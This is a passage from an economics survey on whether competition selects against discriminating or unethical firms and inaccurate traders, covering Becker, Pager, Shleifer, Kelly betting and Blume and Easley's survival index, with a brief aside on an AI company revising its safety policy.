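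The period after 2000 includes the 2008–09 recession, and the earlier period has nothing comparable. A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* series raised this point about the 2018 version and said the effect on the result was unclear. If the recession caused much of the decline, the response may recover, and the estimate would describe a bad decade rather than a lasting change in how American markets work.

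### Becker's prejudiced employer

Firms in these studies fall behind because they do something badly or have too few customers. Others have higher costs because their owners want something besides profit. Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) is the best-known analysis of such a motive. Becker described employers' racial prejudice as a taste for avoiding some people, and measured it by what an employer would give up to satisfy it. He wrote that an employer who discriminates must "either pay or forfeit income for this privilege".

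Employers who discriminate lose money because they pay higher wages than they need to. When many employers refuse to hire black workers, the workers they turn away have fewer offers and accept lower pay, although they are equally productive. An employer without the prejudice can hire them at the lower wage, undercut employers who discriminate and expand. Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1973 that if any firms do not discriminate at all, only those firms survive in the long run.

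Arrow's conclusion holds only while discrimination costs money. As unprejudiced firms expand, they hire more black workers and bid up their wages. If this competition closes the wage gap while some prejudiced employers are still in business, they can go on hiring only white workers at no extra cost.

*Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (Pager 2016) lists other reasons economists have proposed for why discrimination can last. Job seekers may hear about vacancies only through segregated networks, and workers and employers may have trouble finding each other. Replacing a workforce is also expensive. Some economists argue that employers use race as a rough guide to productivity when they know little about an applicant. If the guide were accurate on average, using it would not reduce profit, so competition would not eliminate the practice.

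The most direct reply to Becker is that an owner can accept a lower return. Suppose a workshop has £500,000 of capital, all of it the owner's, and the normal return in the trade is 8%, or £40,000 a year. The owner spends an extra £15,000 a year on wages to avoid hiring black workers, which leaves £25,000, a return of 5%. If the owner lives on that, the workshop keeps its capital and need never close.

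A rival without the prejudice could earn £40,000 a year from the same workshop and would pay up to £500,000 for it. If the owner sold at that price and invested the money at 8%, they would gain £15,000 a year. But an owner who values indulging the prejudice at more than that will refuse to sell. Dutta and Radner's cautious owners, who give up part of their firm's value to make it last, can stay in business for a similar reason.

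The reply is much weaker if the money belongs to someone else. If the owner had borrowed the whole £500,000 at 6%, the workshop would pay £30,000 in interest and lose £5,000 a year. An unprejudiced rival with the same loan would still clear £10,000. Shareholders who care only about their return would also want to replace a manager who wasted £15,000 a year. Even without debt, the workshop would lose market share in a growing industry, like the bakery that only covers its costs.

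### Testing the prediction on employers

Becker's argument predicts that employers who discriminate earn less, grow more slowly and close sooner. In 2002 Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske tested the first two predictions for discrimination against women, using data on American manufacturing plants. If prejudice keeps women's wages below the value of what they produce, plants that employ more women should be more profitable. They found this, especially among plants with market power, which face less competition to drive the prejudice out. But over five years, they did not find that plants employing fewer women grew more slowly or were more likely to change owners.

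Those results are consistent with owners paying for their prejudice out of profits that competition does not threaten. As Pager points out, they are also consistent with other explanations. Five years may be too short for selection to work, and the share of women in a plant can reflect the kind of work done there as well as the prejudices of whoever hires.

Closures are easier to observe among start-ups, because many fail early. In *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, Weber and Zulehner (2014) followed new Austrian firms through records that link employers to their workers. They treated a low proportion of women, relative to the industry average, as a sign of prejudice. According to the 2009 version of the paper, firms that started with the fewest women closed about 18 months earlier than firms with a median proportion, but firms at the median survived as long as those with the most women.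 Extreme prejudice therefore seems to shorten a firm's life, while a moderate preference for men may cost too little to matter. The measure is indirect, since a founder who hires almost no women may also have a narrow circle of contacts or little skill in recruiting.

To measure discrimination directly, Pager and her colleagues sent teams of three young men to apply in person for jobs at 170 businesses in New York City in 2004. Each team had one white, one Latino and one black applicant, matched for age, appearance and manner, with equivalent invented CVs. The white applicants received a callback or job offer in 31% of cases, the Latino applicants in 25% and the black applicants in 15%. The white and Latino rates did not differ significantly, so Pager's main measure compared how a business treated the black applicant with how it treated the other two.

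She then found 139 of the businesses in a commercial database and checked which were still listed in 2010. By then the financial crisis of 2008 had closed a record number of firms. Of the 33 businesses that had discriminated, 36% were no longer listed, compared with 17% of the other 106. The association was about as strong after Pager controlled for each business's size, sales and industry.

The percentages represent 12 closures among the discriminating businesses and 18 among the rest. If the discriminating businesses had closed at the same rate as the others, five or six would have closed, so the result depends on about six extra closures. The odds of closing were 2.8 times as high for discriminating businesses, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 6.7. Each business was also classified by how it treated three applicants, and some employers may have turned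 the black applicant away for reasons unrelated to race.

Pager was cautious about whether discrimination itself caused the closures. Employers often told interviewers that they hired on a "gut feeling", and people who hire this way may also borrow and invest on instinct. Discrimination would then be a sign of the poor management that closed the firm, and a prejudiced owner who ran everything else well would be unlikely to fail because of the prejudice. Of the 33 discriminating businesses, 21 were still open after six years that included a severe recession.

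### When scruples cost money

Becker's argument suggests that competition works against prejudice, but it applies to any taste that raises costs, including the wish to behave well. Andrei Shleifer made this case in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), using the examples of child labour, corruption, very high executive pay, the manipulation of company earnings and the commercial activities of universities. He argued that critics often blame such conduct on greed when competition may be the cause. If an unethical practice lowers costs, the firms that adopt it can cut their prices, and firms that refuse must follow them or lose business.

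Suppose importers at a port pay £100 for a product and a further £20 in duty. One importer bribes a customs officer with £5 to waive the duty, so the product costs that importer £105. If others do the same, competition may bring the price down to £110. An honest importer, whose cost is £120, then loses £10 on every sale. Importers who started out honest would have to pay bribes or leave the trade, unless they had money to cover the losses.

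The reply about low returns applies here as well. An honest importer with some other advantage, such as a better warehouse, could use it to cover the £10 and stay in business with less profit. An owner who accepts a 5% return to avoid employing children has the same accounts as Becker's prejudiced owner. Competition puts pressure on both owners because it acts on costs, whatever the reason for them.

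Shleifer thought competition could also support ethics in the long run, because it makes societies richer and richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical conduct, both as consumers and through law enforcement. If the port hires honest officers, every importer pays the £20 and no one loses a sale by being honest. But this benefit may take decades to arrive, and the importer who loses £10 a sale may go out of business within months.

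### Closing down or changing conduct

A practice can become rarer under competition because the firms that had it closed, which is selection, or because they gave it up, which is adaptation. You cannot tell the two apart from an industry average. For example, five plants might produce 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 units from the same inputs, an average of 100. If competition closes the weakest plant, the average rises to 110. If all five survive and each improves by 10%, the average also rises to 110.

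Closure removes the least productive plants and leaves the best plant at 140, while improvement raises the best plant to 154. Backus (2019), in *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, used this difference to find out why firms in more competitive markets tend to be more productive. He studied American ready-mix concrete plants, using census data from 1982, 1987 and 1992. Concrete starts to harden in the lorry, so plants compete only with others nearby, and the country has hundreds of separate local markets. The census recorded output in cubic yards, so prices could not distort the productivity comparison.

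About a third of the concrete plants disappeared between one five-year census and the next, roughly 8% a year, so selection had plenty of opportunity to act. Less productive plants closed more often, as earlier studies had found. But Backus found no sign that selection was stronger where competition was stronger, and customers did not shift towards productive plants any faster in competitive markets. The higher productivity of those markets came from changes inside firms rather than the closure of weak plants. Backus found limited evidence that plants facing more competition specialised more and used more managers.

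Adaptation appears in the studies of discrimination too. The Austrian start-ups that began with very few women and survived later hired more. A study that recorded only their original staff would count them as survivors with few women, although their hiring had become more like their rivals'. Pager's comparison has the same limit, because a business that discriminated in 2004 and stopped in 2006 would still appear among the discriminating businesses that lasted.

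An owner with a costly motive can adapt much sooner than selection can remove the firm. It takes years of low returns to exhaust a firm's capital, but an owner who expects those returns can change a policy in an afternoon. The prospect of a rival without the costly practice may be enough to prompt the change, even if no such rival exists yet. Adaptation is also easier to reverse than a firm's closure. An employer who hires women only because refusing costs too much may still have the motive to refuse, and may go back to refusing if the cost falls.

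The AI company Anthropic changed its conduct in this way without any threat of closure. In its Responsible Scaling Policy for managing the dangers of more capable models, it had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The news organisation Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had revised the policy and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

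An AI company that pauses loses time and sales while its rivals continue to work, and how much it loses depends on how close those rivals are. A company that is a year ahead can stop for three months and still lead, but a company that is level with its rivals falls behind. Under the revised policy, Anthropic's willingness to pause depends on that loss. A company can have several motives for rewriting a policy, and this one case doesn't show how often competition leads AI companies to do so. But the new condition explicitly mentions competitors, and a count of company closures would have missed the change.

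## Why accurate traders win in the standard model

Selection among real firms is loose, partly because owners choose how much profit to reinvest and can change their conduct before competition closes them down. Economists who study traders avoid both complications by specifying how each trader saves and what each believes, then working out who ends up with the wealth. Their central result supports the market selection hypothesis. If all traders are equally patient and can bet on every possible event, and at least one of them has correct beliefs, then the share of wealth held by traders who persist in wrong beliefs shrinks toward zero.

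### A gambler who reinvests

The argument began with gambling. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a private wire and can still bet at the original odds. If the wire is always right, the gambler can stake everything on each game and double his money every time. Kelly asked how much the gambler should stake if the wire is sometimes wrong.

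Betting at even odds with a wire that is right 60% of the time is like betting on a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. If the gambler stakes everything on heads, the first tails ruins him. Kelly therefore had him stake a fixed fraction f of his capital, which multiplies the capital by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Since about 60% of the rounds are wins in the long run, the logarithm of his capital grows per round by

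G = 0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f).

G is highest when f is 0.2, the difference between the chance of winning and the chance of losing. The table shows what £100 becomes after 100 rounds.

| Fraction staked | Capital after 60 wins and 40 losses | Average over all possible runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £450 | £724 |
| 20% | £749 | £5,050 |
| 40% | £78 | £220,000 |
| 100% | £0 | £8.3 billion |

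The averages in the last column are so high because a few extremely lucky runs produce enormous fortunes. A gambler who stakes everything needs 100 heads in a row to have any money left.

The Kelly rule is to bet so that capital grows as fast as possible in the long run. At even odds, betting 20% of capital on heads and keeping the rest is equivalent to betting 60% on heads and 40% on tails, because the money on tails cancels an equal amount on heads. Kelly showed that if the gambler divides all his capital among the outcomes and the bookmaker takes no cut, the best share to bet on each outcome equals its probability, whatever the odds. The odds affect only how fast his money grows.

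The Kelly rule is best only when the gambler reinvests his winnings, and Kelly did not assume that the gambler cares about growth rates. He gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should put the whole dollar on the event with the highest expected return, and over time he will almost certainly get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently.

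### When the bets determine the odds

Kelly's bookmaker must have unlimited money, since he keeps offering even odds on a coin that favours the gambler. In a market, one trader's winnings come from other traders, and the odds depend on how all the traders bet. Kelly noted that this also happens at racetracks where the winners share a pool of stakes. If a horse pays too well for its chances, bettors back it and the payout falls. He thought the same feedback probably occurred in stock market speculation.

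Economists model such a market with Arrow securities, each of which pays £1 if a particular state of the world occurs and nothing otherwise. The price of the security that pays on heads equals the share of all invested money that traders put on it, just as the odds in a racetrack pool depend on how much money is on each horse.

In 1992 Blume and Easley worked out which rules win in a market of this kind. Their traders each follow a savings rule and a portfolio rule, which need not come from rational calculation. The rule with the highest expected growth of wealth share wins. A trader has such a rule if they save at least as large a fraction of their wealth as anyone else and divide the savings among the claims according to the true probabilities. If only one trader has the best rule, that trader eventually holds all the wealth, and prices become what they would be if nobody else were in the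 market.

This is the Kelly rule with a savings rate added. A rational trader chooses it if they have correct beliefs, are patient enough to save as much as anyone else, and value wealth by its logarithm, so that going from £100 to £200 is worth as much to them as going from £200 to £400. Many rational people are bolder or more cautious than that, so their portfolios grow more slowly than they could, and they can lose to people whose rules make no sense.

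Suppose Clara and Dan bet at Kelly's even odds and reinvest everything. Clara knows that the chance of heads is 0.6, but her utility is the square root of her wealth, so she takes more risk than someone with logarithmic utility. She maximises her expected utility by putting 69% of her money on heads and 31% on tails. Dan knows nothing about the coin and puts 55% on heads and 45% on tails out of habit. After 500 rounds in which 60% of the tosses land heads, Clara has about 1.7 times her original money and Dan has about 1,850 times his.

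Clara has made no mistake by her own standards, since she accepts a worse typical result for a small chance of a vast fortune. But her wealth share tends to zero while Dan's tends to one. So in a market where nobody uses the best rule, the traders who become richest need not be the best forecasters. The 1992 result was a problem for the market selection hypothesis, because accuracy was certain to help only traders who also had the right attitude to risk.

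### Wealth shares and Bayes's rule

The link between wealth and accuracy is simplest when all traders save the same fraction of their wealth and divide their savings according to their beliefs, as they do if they have logarithmic utility and equal discount factors. Suppose trader A correctly believes that a coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads, and trader B believes the chance is 0.5. Each has £50 to invest. A puts £30 on heads and £20 on tails, and B puts £25 on each. Together they put £55 on heads and £45 on tails, so a claim that pays £1 on heads costs £0.55. If the coin lands heads, A receives 30/55 of the £100, and A's share of the wealth rises from 50% to 54.5%.

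A statistician who does not bet might think the chance of heads is either 0.6 or 0.5 and consider the two equally likely. After seeing heads, she uses Bayes's rule to multiply the probability of each theory by the chance of heads under that theory, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Her probability that the chance is 0.6 rises from 50% to 54.5%, the same as A's share of the wealth.

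The match is exact after every toss. A trader's new wealth share equals the old share times the probability the trader gave the outcome, divided by the outcome's price. Bayes's rule has the same form, with the statistician's overall forecast in place of the price. The table shows five tosses.

| Toss | A's wealth share, or the statistician's probability for A's theory | Price of heads for the next toss, or the statistician's forecast |
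|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 0.550 |
| Heads | 54.5% | 0.555 |
| Heads | 59.0% | 0.559 |
| Tails | 53.5% | 0.554 |
| Heads | 58.0% | 0.558 |
| Tails | 52.5% | 0.553 |

Blume and Easley therefore describe the market as a Bayesian learner. Neither trader changes their mind, but the price changes exactly as the forecast of someone learning from the tosses would. The identity also connects the market to evolutionary theory. Norman, an Oxford economist, shows that when utility is logarithmic and some further conditions hold, consumption shares follow the replicator dynamics, a standard equation of evolutionary game theory in which a type's share grows if its payoff is above average.

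To compare A with B, it doesn't matter who else is in the market. All traders pay the same prices, so prices cancel out of the ratio of any two traders' wealth, as Easley and colleagues point out. Each time the coin lands heads, the ratio of A's wealth to B's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5. Each time it lands tails, the ratio is multiplied by 0.4/0.5. The logarithm of the ratio therefore increases per round by an average of

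0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.0201,

using natural logarithms. This is the relative entropy of B's beliefs. For any trader, one takes each possible outcome, multiplies its true probability by the logarithm of the true probability divided by the trader's probability, and adds up the results. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. A's relative entropy is zero, so the gap between the two traders is 0.0201 per round. Kelly's gambler has the same growth rate when he stakes 20%, because even odds correspond to B's belief that heads and tails are equally likely.

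B's share of the wealth falls from half to 1% when the ratio reaches 99 to 1. The logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so this takes about 228 rounds if heads come up 60% of the time. B may do better than this in an actual run of tosses, as the last column of the next table shows.

| Rounds | B's wealth share if 60% of tosses are heads | Chance that B is richer than A |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27% | 23% |
| 100 | 12% | 18% |
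| 228 | 1% | 6% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 1% |

B loses wealth much more slowly if the error is smaller. If B believed that the chance of heads was 0.59, the gap would be about 0.0002 per round, and the fall to 1% would take about 22,000 rounds. With an error a tenth as large, the fall takes almost a hundred times as long. If each round were a trading day, B would be down to 1% after about eleven months with a belief of 0.5, and after nearly ninety years with a belief of 0.59.

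Starting wealth affects only how long A takes to win. If A began with a millionth of B's wealth, A would typically hold 99% of the total after about 914 rounds.

In the long run, the price cannot be more accurate than the best-informed trader. If nobody has correct beliefs, wealth goes to whoever has the lowest relative entropy, and the price settles at that trader's mistaken belief. This can even make the price less accurate. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.6, one trader believes 0.5 and another believes 0.7. If they start with equal wealth, their errors cancel and the price is correct at 0.6. But the trader who believes 0.5 has a slightly lower relative entropy (0.0201 against 0.0226), so that trader eventually takes all the wealth and the price falls to 0.5. The accuracy gained when opposite errors cancel is usually called the *wisdom of the crowd*. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic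 economies* criticizes the standard models because their markets lose this accuracy by selecting the single most accurate trader.

### Traders who decide how much to save

In the examples so far, all traders save at the same rate by assumption. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose both how much to save and how to invest their savings. In his model, all income comes from a fixed set of assets whose payouts vary. He found that among traders with the same discount factor, those who make accurate predictions become the most prosperous, and those who make inaccurate ones are driven out of the market. Prices then approach what they would be if everyone had correct expectations.

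Sandroni's result, unlike the 1992 one, does not require the accurate trader to have logarithmic utility. In 2006, Blume and Easley generalised it to every Pareto-optimal division of consumption among traders, meaning any division in which no trader can gain, by their own beliefs and preferences, unless another loses. They showed that when total consumption is bounded, discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives. Any equilibrium with complete markets is Pareto optimal, so the result covers these equilibria.

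Blume and Easley also explain the result without equations. Suppose A and B can trade claims on consumption in every possible endless series of tosses. A is certain that 60% of the tosses will be heads in the long run, while B is certain that half will be. B therefore regards any series with 60% heads as impossible, and willingly gives A all of B's consumption in such series in return for A's consumption in series with 50% heads. Each thinks they have given up nothing. Since the chance of heads is 0.6, the series that occurs has 60% heads in the long run, and B has no consumption in it.

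### The survival index

The formal proof starts from how each trader chooses consumption. Complete markets let traders buy consumption for any future date and any history of tosses up to that date. A trader buys more of it until the last unit is worth exactly its price. For consumption at date t after a given history, this gives the condition

β^t × P × u′(c) = μ × price.

β is the trader's discount factor, and P is the probability the trader assigns to the history. The marginal utility u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption to someone who already consumes c. The constant μ is the value to the trader of a little more wealth at the start, so it is lower for richer traders.

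A and B face the same price, so dividing B's condition by A's removes it:

u′(c) of B / u′(c) of A = κ × (β of A / β of B)^t × (P of A / P of B),

where κ is a constant that depends on their starting wealth. B's marginal utility rises relative to A's if A is more patient, or if A gave a higher probability to the tosses that actually happened.

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Over many rounds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities grows on average by the gap between the traders' relative entropies, for the same reason that the wealth ratio did. The logarithm of the ratio of marginal utilities therefore drifts by

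(log β − relative entropy) for A, minus (log β − relative entropy) for B,

in each round. Blume and Easley call the expression in brackets a trader's survival index. Chance makes the ratio fluctuate around this drift, but by the law of large numbers the fluctuations become negligible relative to the number of rounds.

Suppose A has a higher survival index than B. The ratio of B's marginal utility to A's then grows without limit. A can never consume more than the economy's total output, which stays below a fixed limit, so A's marginal utility stays above some positive number. The ratio can therefore grow without limit only if B's marginal utility does, which happens only if B's consumption tends to zero. So B vanishes, and the same holds for any trader whose survival index is below the highest in the market.

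The proof uses four assumptions:

1. Markets are complete, so all traders face the same price for consumption after any history. If some claims do not exist, traders with correct beliefs may be unable to bet against those who are wrong.
2. Total consumption stays between two positive limits. If it grew for ever, A's marginal utility could also fall to zero.
3. Traders never become satiated, each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and the first scrap of consumption is extremely valuable.
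4. Every trader gives some probability to anything that can happen. A trader who puts nothing on an outcome that does occur loses everything at once.

When the first two assumptions fail, so can the result.

### Why attitude to risk drops out

A trader's attitude to risk enters the equation only through marginal utility and does not affect the drift. Whatever the shape of the trader's utility function, consumption must tend to zero if marginal utility grows without limit.

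Clara did badly against Dan because Kelly's odds stayed even however much the bettors won. If a claim on heads were priced at 0.6 and a claim on tails at 0.4, Clara would put 60% of her money on heads, as the Kelly rule requires. Her boldness affects her portfolio only when prices differ from her beliefs. As traders with correct beliefs take over a bounded market, the price approaches the true probability. She can also change how much she saves.

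Attitude to risk still affects how fast B's share of consumption falls. More cautious traders make smaller bets when they disagree, so less wealth changes hands after each toss. Economists measure this caution by the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. Suppose A and B are equally patient and start with equal consumption. If both have logarithmic utility, B's share falls to 1% in about 228 rounds. The fall takes about 913 rounds if both have a coefficient of 4 and about 114 if it is 0.5.

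### How much patience makes up for an error

The index adds patience and accuracy, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Suppose A's discount factor is 0.95. With logarithmic utility, A consumes 5% of wealth in every round and invests the rest. A's relative entropy is zero, so A's survival index is log 0.95, or about −0.0513.

B's relative entropy is 0.0201, so to survive B needs a discount factor at least exp(0.0201) times A's, or about 0.969. If B's discount factor is lower than that, B vanishes, and if it is higher, A vanishes. B can thus make up for believing that the coin is fair, when it lands heads 60% of the time, by consuming about 3.1% of its wealth per round instead of 5%.

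If B had a discount factor of 0.98, A's share of the wealth would fall from half to 1% in about 419 rounds. The market odds would then settle at even, although A knew the right odds from the start. Blume and Easley note that differences in patience can therefore leave prices permanently wrong.

Blume and Easley's 2006 paper also covers traders who start without knowing the probabilities and revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule. If traders are equally patient and some learn the truth, the rest vanish. Even if all of them learn it, some may still vanish, because others had less to learn and made fewer mistakes along the way.

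Suppose two traders bet on football matches that can end in a win, a draw or a loss. One rightly assumes that wins and losses are equally likely, so she has to estimate only the chance of a draw. The other makes no such assumption, so he has to estimate two chances. Both eventually learn the right probabilities, but his wealth relative to hers shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of matches. After 10,000 matches it has fallen by a factor of about a hundred. His loss per match tends to zero, so the two traders' long-run averages look the same.

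### Ties

The theorem does not determine what happens to traders who share the highest survival index. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) examines this case for traders with fixed beliefs. When the indices are equal, the ratio of marginal utilities has no drift and rises and falls only by chance.

Suppose a coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads. One trader believes the chance is 0.5, and another, equally patient, believes it is about 0.695. The two beliefs have the same relative entropy from the truth, so both traders survive. Each repeatedly comes close to holding all the wealth, and the price swings between their two beliefs without settling at 0.6.

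A trader needs the highest index to survive, but in a market with four or more possible states, a trader who ties for the highest can still vanish. This happens when the trader's beliefs lie, in a precise geometric sense, between those of the others who tie, so that any run of luck favours one of the others more. Exact ties are unlikely if traders' beliefs and discount factors are unrelated, and even a slight difference between two indices is enough to produce a winner.

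### What the index leaves out

The theorem ranks traders by patience and accuracy, neither of which measures how well off they are. B declines because of trades that B wanted to make. B would have refused them if B had seen the future, but Pareto optimality is judged by each trader's own beliefs. An impatient trader who vanishes has not made a mistake, and neither has the investor who drew large dividends for thirty years.

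The index also doesn't measure the worth of what traders buy. These models have a single consumption good, and u′(c) measures only what one more unit of it is worth to the trader who buys it. One trader may spend 5% of their wealth each round on fireworks, and another may spend the same share on a hospital for strangers, as an agent that serves humans might. If both are equally accurate and follow the same savings rule, they have the same survival index. If either traded against an equally accurate trader who spends only 3%, their share of the wealth would fall from half to 1% in about 221 rounds, slightly sooner than B's did because of B's error about the coin.

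## When inaccurate traders survive

The result that accurate traders win out over equally patient rivals assumes complete markets and limits on total consumption. It also assumes that the traders' own bets determine prices, that there are finitely many traders and that no new ones arrive. Inaccurate traders can survive when one of these assumptions fails, although the best-known argument for their survival has a flaw.

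### Overconfident traders

Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann started the modern debate with two papers on noise traders, people who trade on worthless information as if it were useful. As Blume and Easley recount in their survey, the noise traders in the 1990 paper affect prices and can earn a higher expected return than rational traders because they bear more risk. But De Long and colleagues fixed the number of noise traders in advance, so this model could not show whether they survive.

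In the 1991 paper's model, wealth shifts between traders over time. Each asset's return depends partly on a shock common to all assets and partly on a shock specific to that asset. Noise traders underestimate the specific risk, so they take too much of it and earn a higher expected return. De Long and colleagues argued that although any given noise trader would eventually fall behind, a lucky few would grow rich fast enough to raise the group's share of wealth.

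Blume and Easley examined this argument in a simpler model, in which each trader bets repeatedly on a separate coin at even odds. Suppose every coin lands heads with probability 0.6. Informed traders know this, while noise traders believe the probability is 0.8. Both types have logarithmic utility and consume the same fraction of their wealth, so the table omits consumption.

| Trader | Money on heads | Average growth per round | Typical growth per round |
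|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 60% | 4% | 2% |
| Noise | 80% | 12% | −8% |

The noise traders' average is high because a few of them win almost every toss. A noise trader outperforms an informed trader who sees the same tosses only if more than about 70.7% of the tosses are heads. Out of a million noise traders, about 15,000 would be that lucky over 100 rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, each trader's chance is about one in a trillion, so almost certainly none would be.

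De Long and colleagues let the number of traders go to infinity before letting time run. With infinitely many traders, some noise traders are always lucky enough to keep the group's combined share from vanishing. Blume and Easley showed that with any finite number of traders, that share tends to zero. They consider the finite case the relevant one because real economies have finitely many people. A large group of noise traders can still stay ahead for hundreds of rounds.

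Blume and Easley also object that prices in the 1991 model are set outside the model, so the two kinds of trader never trade with each other. If noise traders held almost all the wealth in a market for claims on one coin, their own trading would push the price of a claim on heads close to 0.8 and the price of a claim on tails to about 0.2. An informed trader could then buy tails cheaply, and their wealth would typically grow about 11% a round faster than that of the noise traders, who would eventually be ruined.

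### Betting against a mistake

To profit from other people's errors, an informed trader needs something to buy or sell. Blume and Easley think the simplest argument for the survival of noise traders is that there may be nothing suitable to trade. In their example, two traders save by buying an asset from a third. The asset doubles their money each period. One of the two correctly expects this, while the other expects it to triple their money.

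The two savers are equally patient and have the same coefficient of relative risk aversion, 0.5. With the example's discount factor of about 0.35, a trader who expects money to grow R-fold saves R/8 of their wealth, so the accurate trader saves 25% and the optimist 37.5%. Both traders' savings actually double each period, so the accurate trader's wealth halves while the optimist keeps 75%. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader holds 12% of their combined wealth after five periods and less than 2% after ten.

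The optimist expects a state of the world that never occurs. The only asset pays something in both states, so this mistake only leads the optimist to save more. If the market offered a separate claim on each state, the optimist would spend everything on the wrong one. Blume and Easley admit that they contrived the example. Their 2006 paper has a more complicated version in which adding the missing claims makes the optimist vanish and lets the accurate trader survive.

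Preferences determine which kind of mistake helps. With relative risk aversion γ and discount factor β, a trader who expects a return of R saves the fraction

β^(1/γ) × R^((1−γ)/γ).

If γ is below 1, a trader who expects higher returns saves more. If γ is 1, as with logarithmic utility, expected returns don't affect saving. If γ is above 1, a trader who expects higher returns feels richer and consumes more now, so a trader who underestimates returns would save the most and come to dominate the market. When γ is not 1, a mistake about returns can therefore have the same effect as greater patience.

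Blume and Easley's 2006 paper also shows how optimists can change other traders' behavior. The optimists' demand raises the asset's price, which lowers the return rational traders can expect. Rational traders may respond by consuming more now and saving less, which is the best choice for them but keeps them from surviving.

Beker and Chattopadhyay studied an economy in which people can trade only money and one risky asset. In one of their examples, a patient trader with correct beliefs disappears. They found that some trader usually disappears in such economies, but that beliefs do not determine which one.

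Limits on borrowing can make markets incomplete too. In the standard model, people can sell claims on all their future income, so a mistaken trader can lose it. Suppose instead that a nurse cannot borrow against next year's salary. Bad investments can wipe out her savings but not her future salary, so she will still have money to live on and invest. *Market Selection with an Endogenous State* (Norman, 2020) cites Cao (2018), among others, for the result that traders with different beliefs can survive when markets are incomplete.

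Accuracy may also be expensive. Sciubba studied an economy in which informed traders pay for their information, and found that uninformed traders do not vanish. They can use prices to learn part of what the informed traders know, without paying for it.

### Growing economies

In an economy of fixed size, each trader's consumption is limited, so a rival who keeps falling behind must end up with almost nothing. In a growing economy, everyone can consume more each year, and a trader's attitude to that growth affects how much they save.

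Consider someone whose consumption will double. If γ is 1, an extra pound will be worth half as much to them as it is now, and if γ is 3 it will be worth an eighth as much. The person with the higher γ has less reason to save for a richer future. When γ is constant for each trader and total consumption grows at rate g, Blume and Easley's adjusted survival index is

log β − relative entropy + (1 − γ)g.

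Economists call γ risk aversion, but Blume and Easley point out that the formula also applies in an economy without risk, where γ matters because it measures how willing a trader is to put off consumption.

Suppose the economy grows at 2% a year and two equally patient traders bet once a year on a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. A knows the probability and has a γ of 3. B always believes the coin is fair, which gives B a relative entropy of 0.0201, but has a γ of 1.5. Leaving out the patience term, A's index is −0.04 and B's is about −0.03. B's index is higher, so B eventually holds nearly all the wealth.

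Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied investors who are wrong about the economy's growth rate. His survival index also combines patience, accuracy and risk aversion, but the investor with the lowest index survives. Investors with incorrect beliefs vanish if everyone has the same preferences, but if preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong can dominate the market.

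Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, studied investors who compare their consumption with a standard set by the economy's past. He found that the investor with the lowest effective risk aversion survives in a growing economy, and that effective risk aversion depends partly on the strength of this comparison habit. If the usual risk-aversion coefficient is above 1, the investor with the strongest habit survives, and if it is below 1, the one with the weakest does. He also found that an investor who wrongly dismisses a public signal as noise can outlast one who trusts it far too much.

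### Surviving without affecting prices, and the reverse

Inaccurate traders can sometimes survive even when all traders have the same preferences. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) studies investors who differ only in their beliefs and can trade in complete markets. It finds that less accurate investors vanish, and stop affecting prices, if either total consumption or relative risk aversion stays below some limit. If neither does, the outcome depends on whether risk aversion grows fast enough to offset the investors' growing disagreement.

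Inaccurate traders can survive if traders dislike a risk of £100 equally whether they earn £20,000 or £20 million. Their relative risk aversion then rises in proportion to their consumption. Suppose two such traders bet on the same coin, and A knows the probability of heads while B believes the coin is fair. A's accuracy steadily adds to the difference between A's consumption and B's, instead of multiplying the ratio.

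For example, suppose A and B each start with 5 units of consumption, the economy grows at 2% a year, and both have constant absolute risk aversion of 1, meaning that each extra unit of consumption lowers marginal utility by the same proportion. A typically pulls ahead by about 0.02 units a year, so after 100 years A consumes about 37.2 units and B 35.2. B's share never falls much below 48% and returns to half in the long run, because the bets B keeps losing become tiny relative to total consumption.

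Few people are likely to become this cautious as they grow richer. Most models assume constant relative risk aversion, and under that assumption investors with less accurate beliefs do vanish if everyone has the same preferences. But Kogan and colleagues call this a "knife-edge case" because the result can fail for utility functions arbitrarily close to that form.

They also separated survival from influence on prices. Their 2006 paper found that investors with incorrect beliefs can affect prices even after their share has fallen to almost nothing. Investors in that model consumed only at a final date, but the 2009 paper shows that this can also happen when people consume along the way, if risk aversion has no upper limit.

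An investor's survival depends on the size of its share of total consumption, whereas its influence on prices depends on how much that share fluctuates. Suppose a mistaken investor consumes 0.9% of the total in one state of the world and 1.1% in another. The accurate investor's consumption differs by only about 0.2%. If the accurate investor's coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2, it values an extra unit of consumption about 0.4% more in the state where it consumes less. If the coefficient is 100, it values that unit about 22% more, and the price of a claim on that state rises accordingly. Prices may therefore remain distorted even as mistaken traders' share shrinks toward zero.

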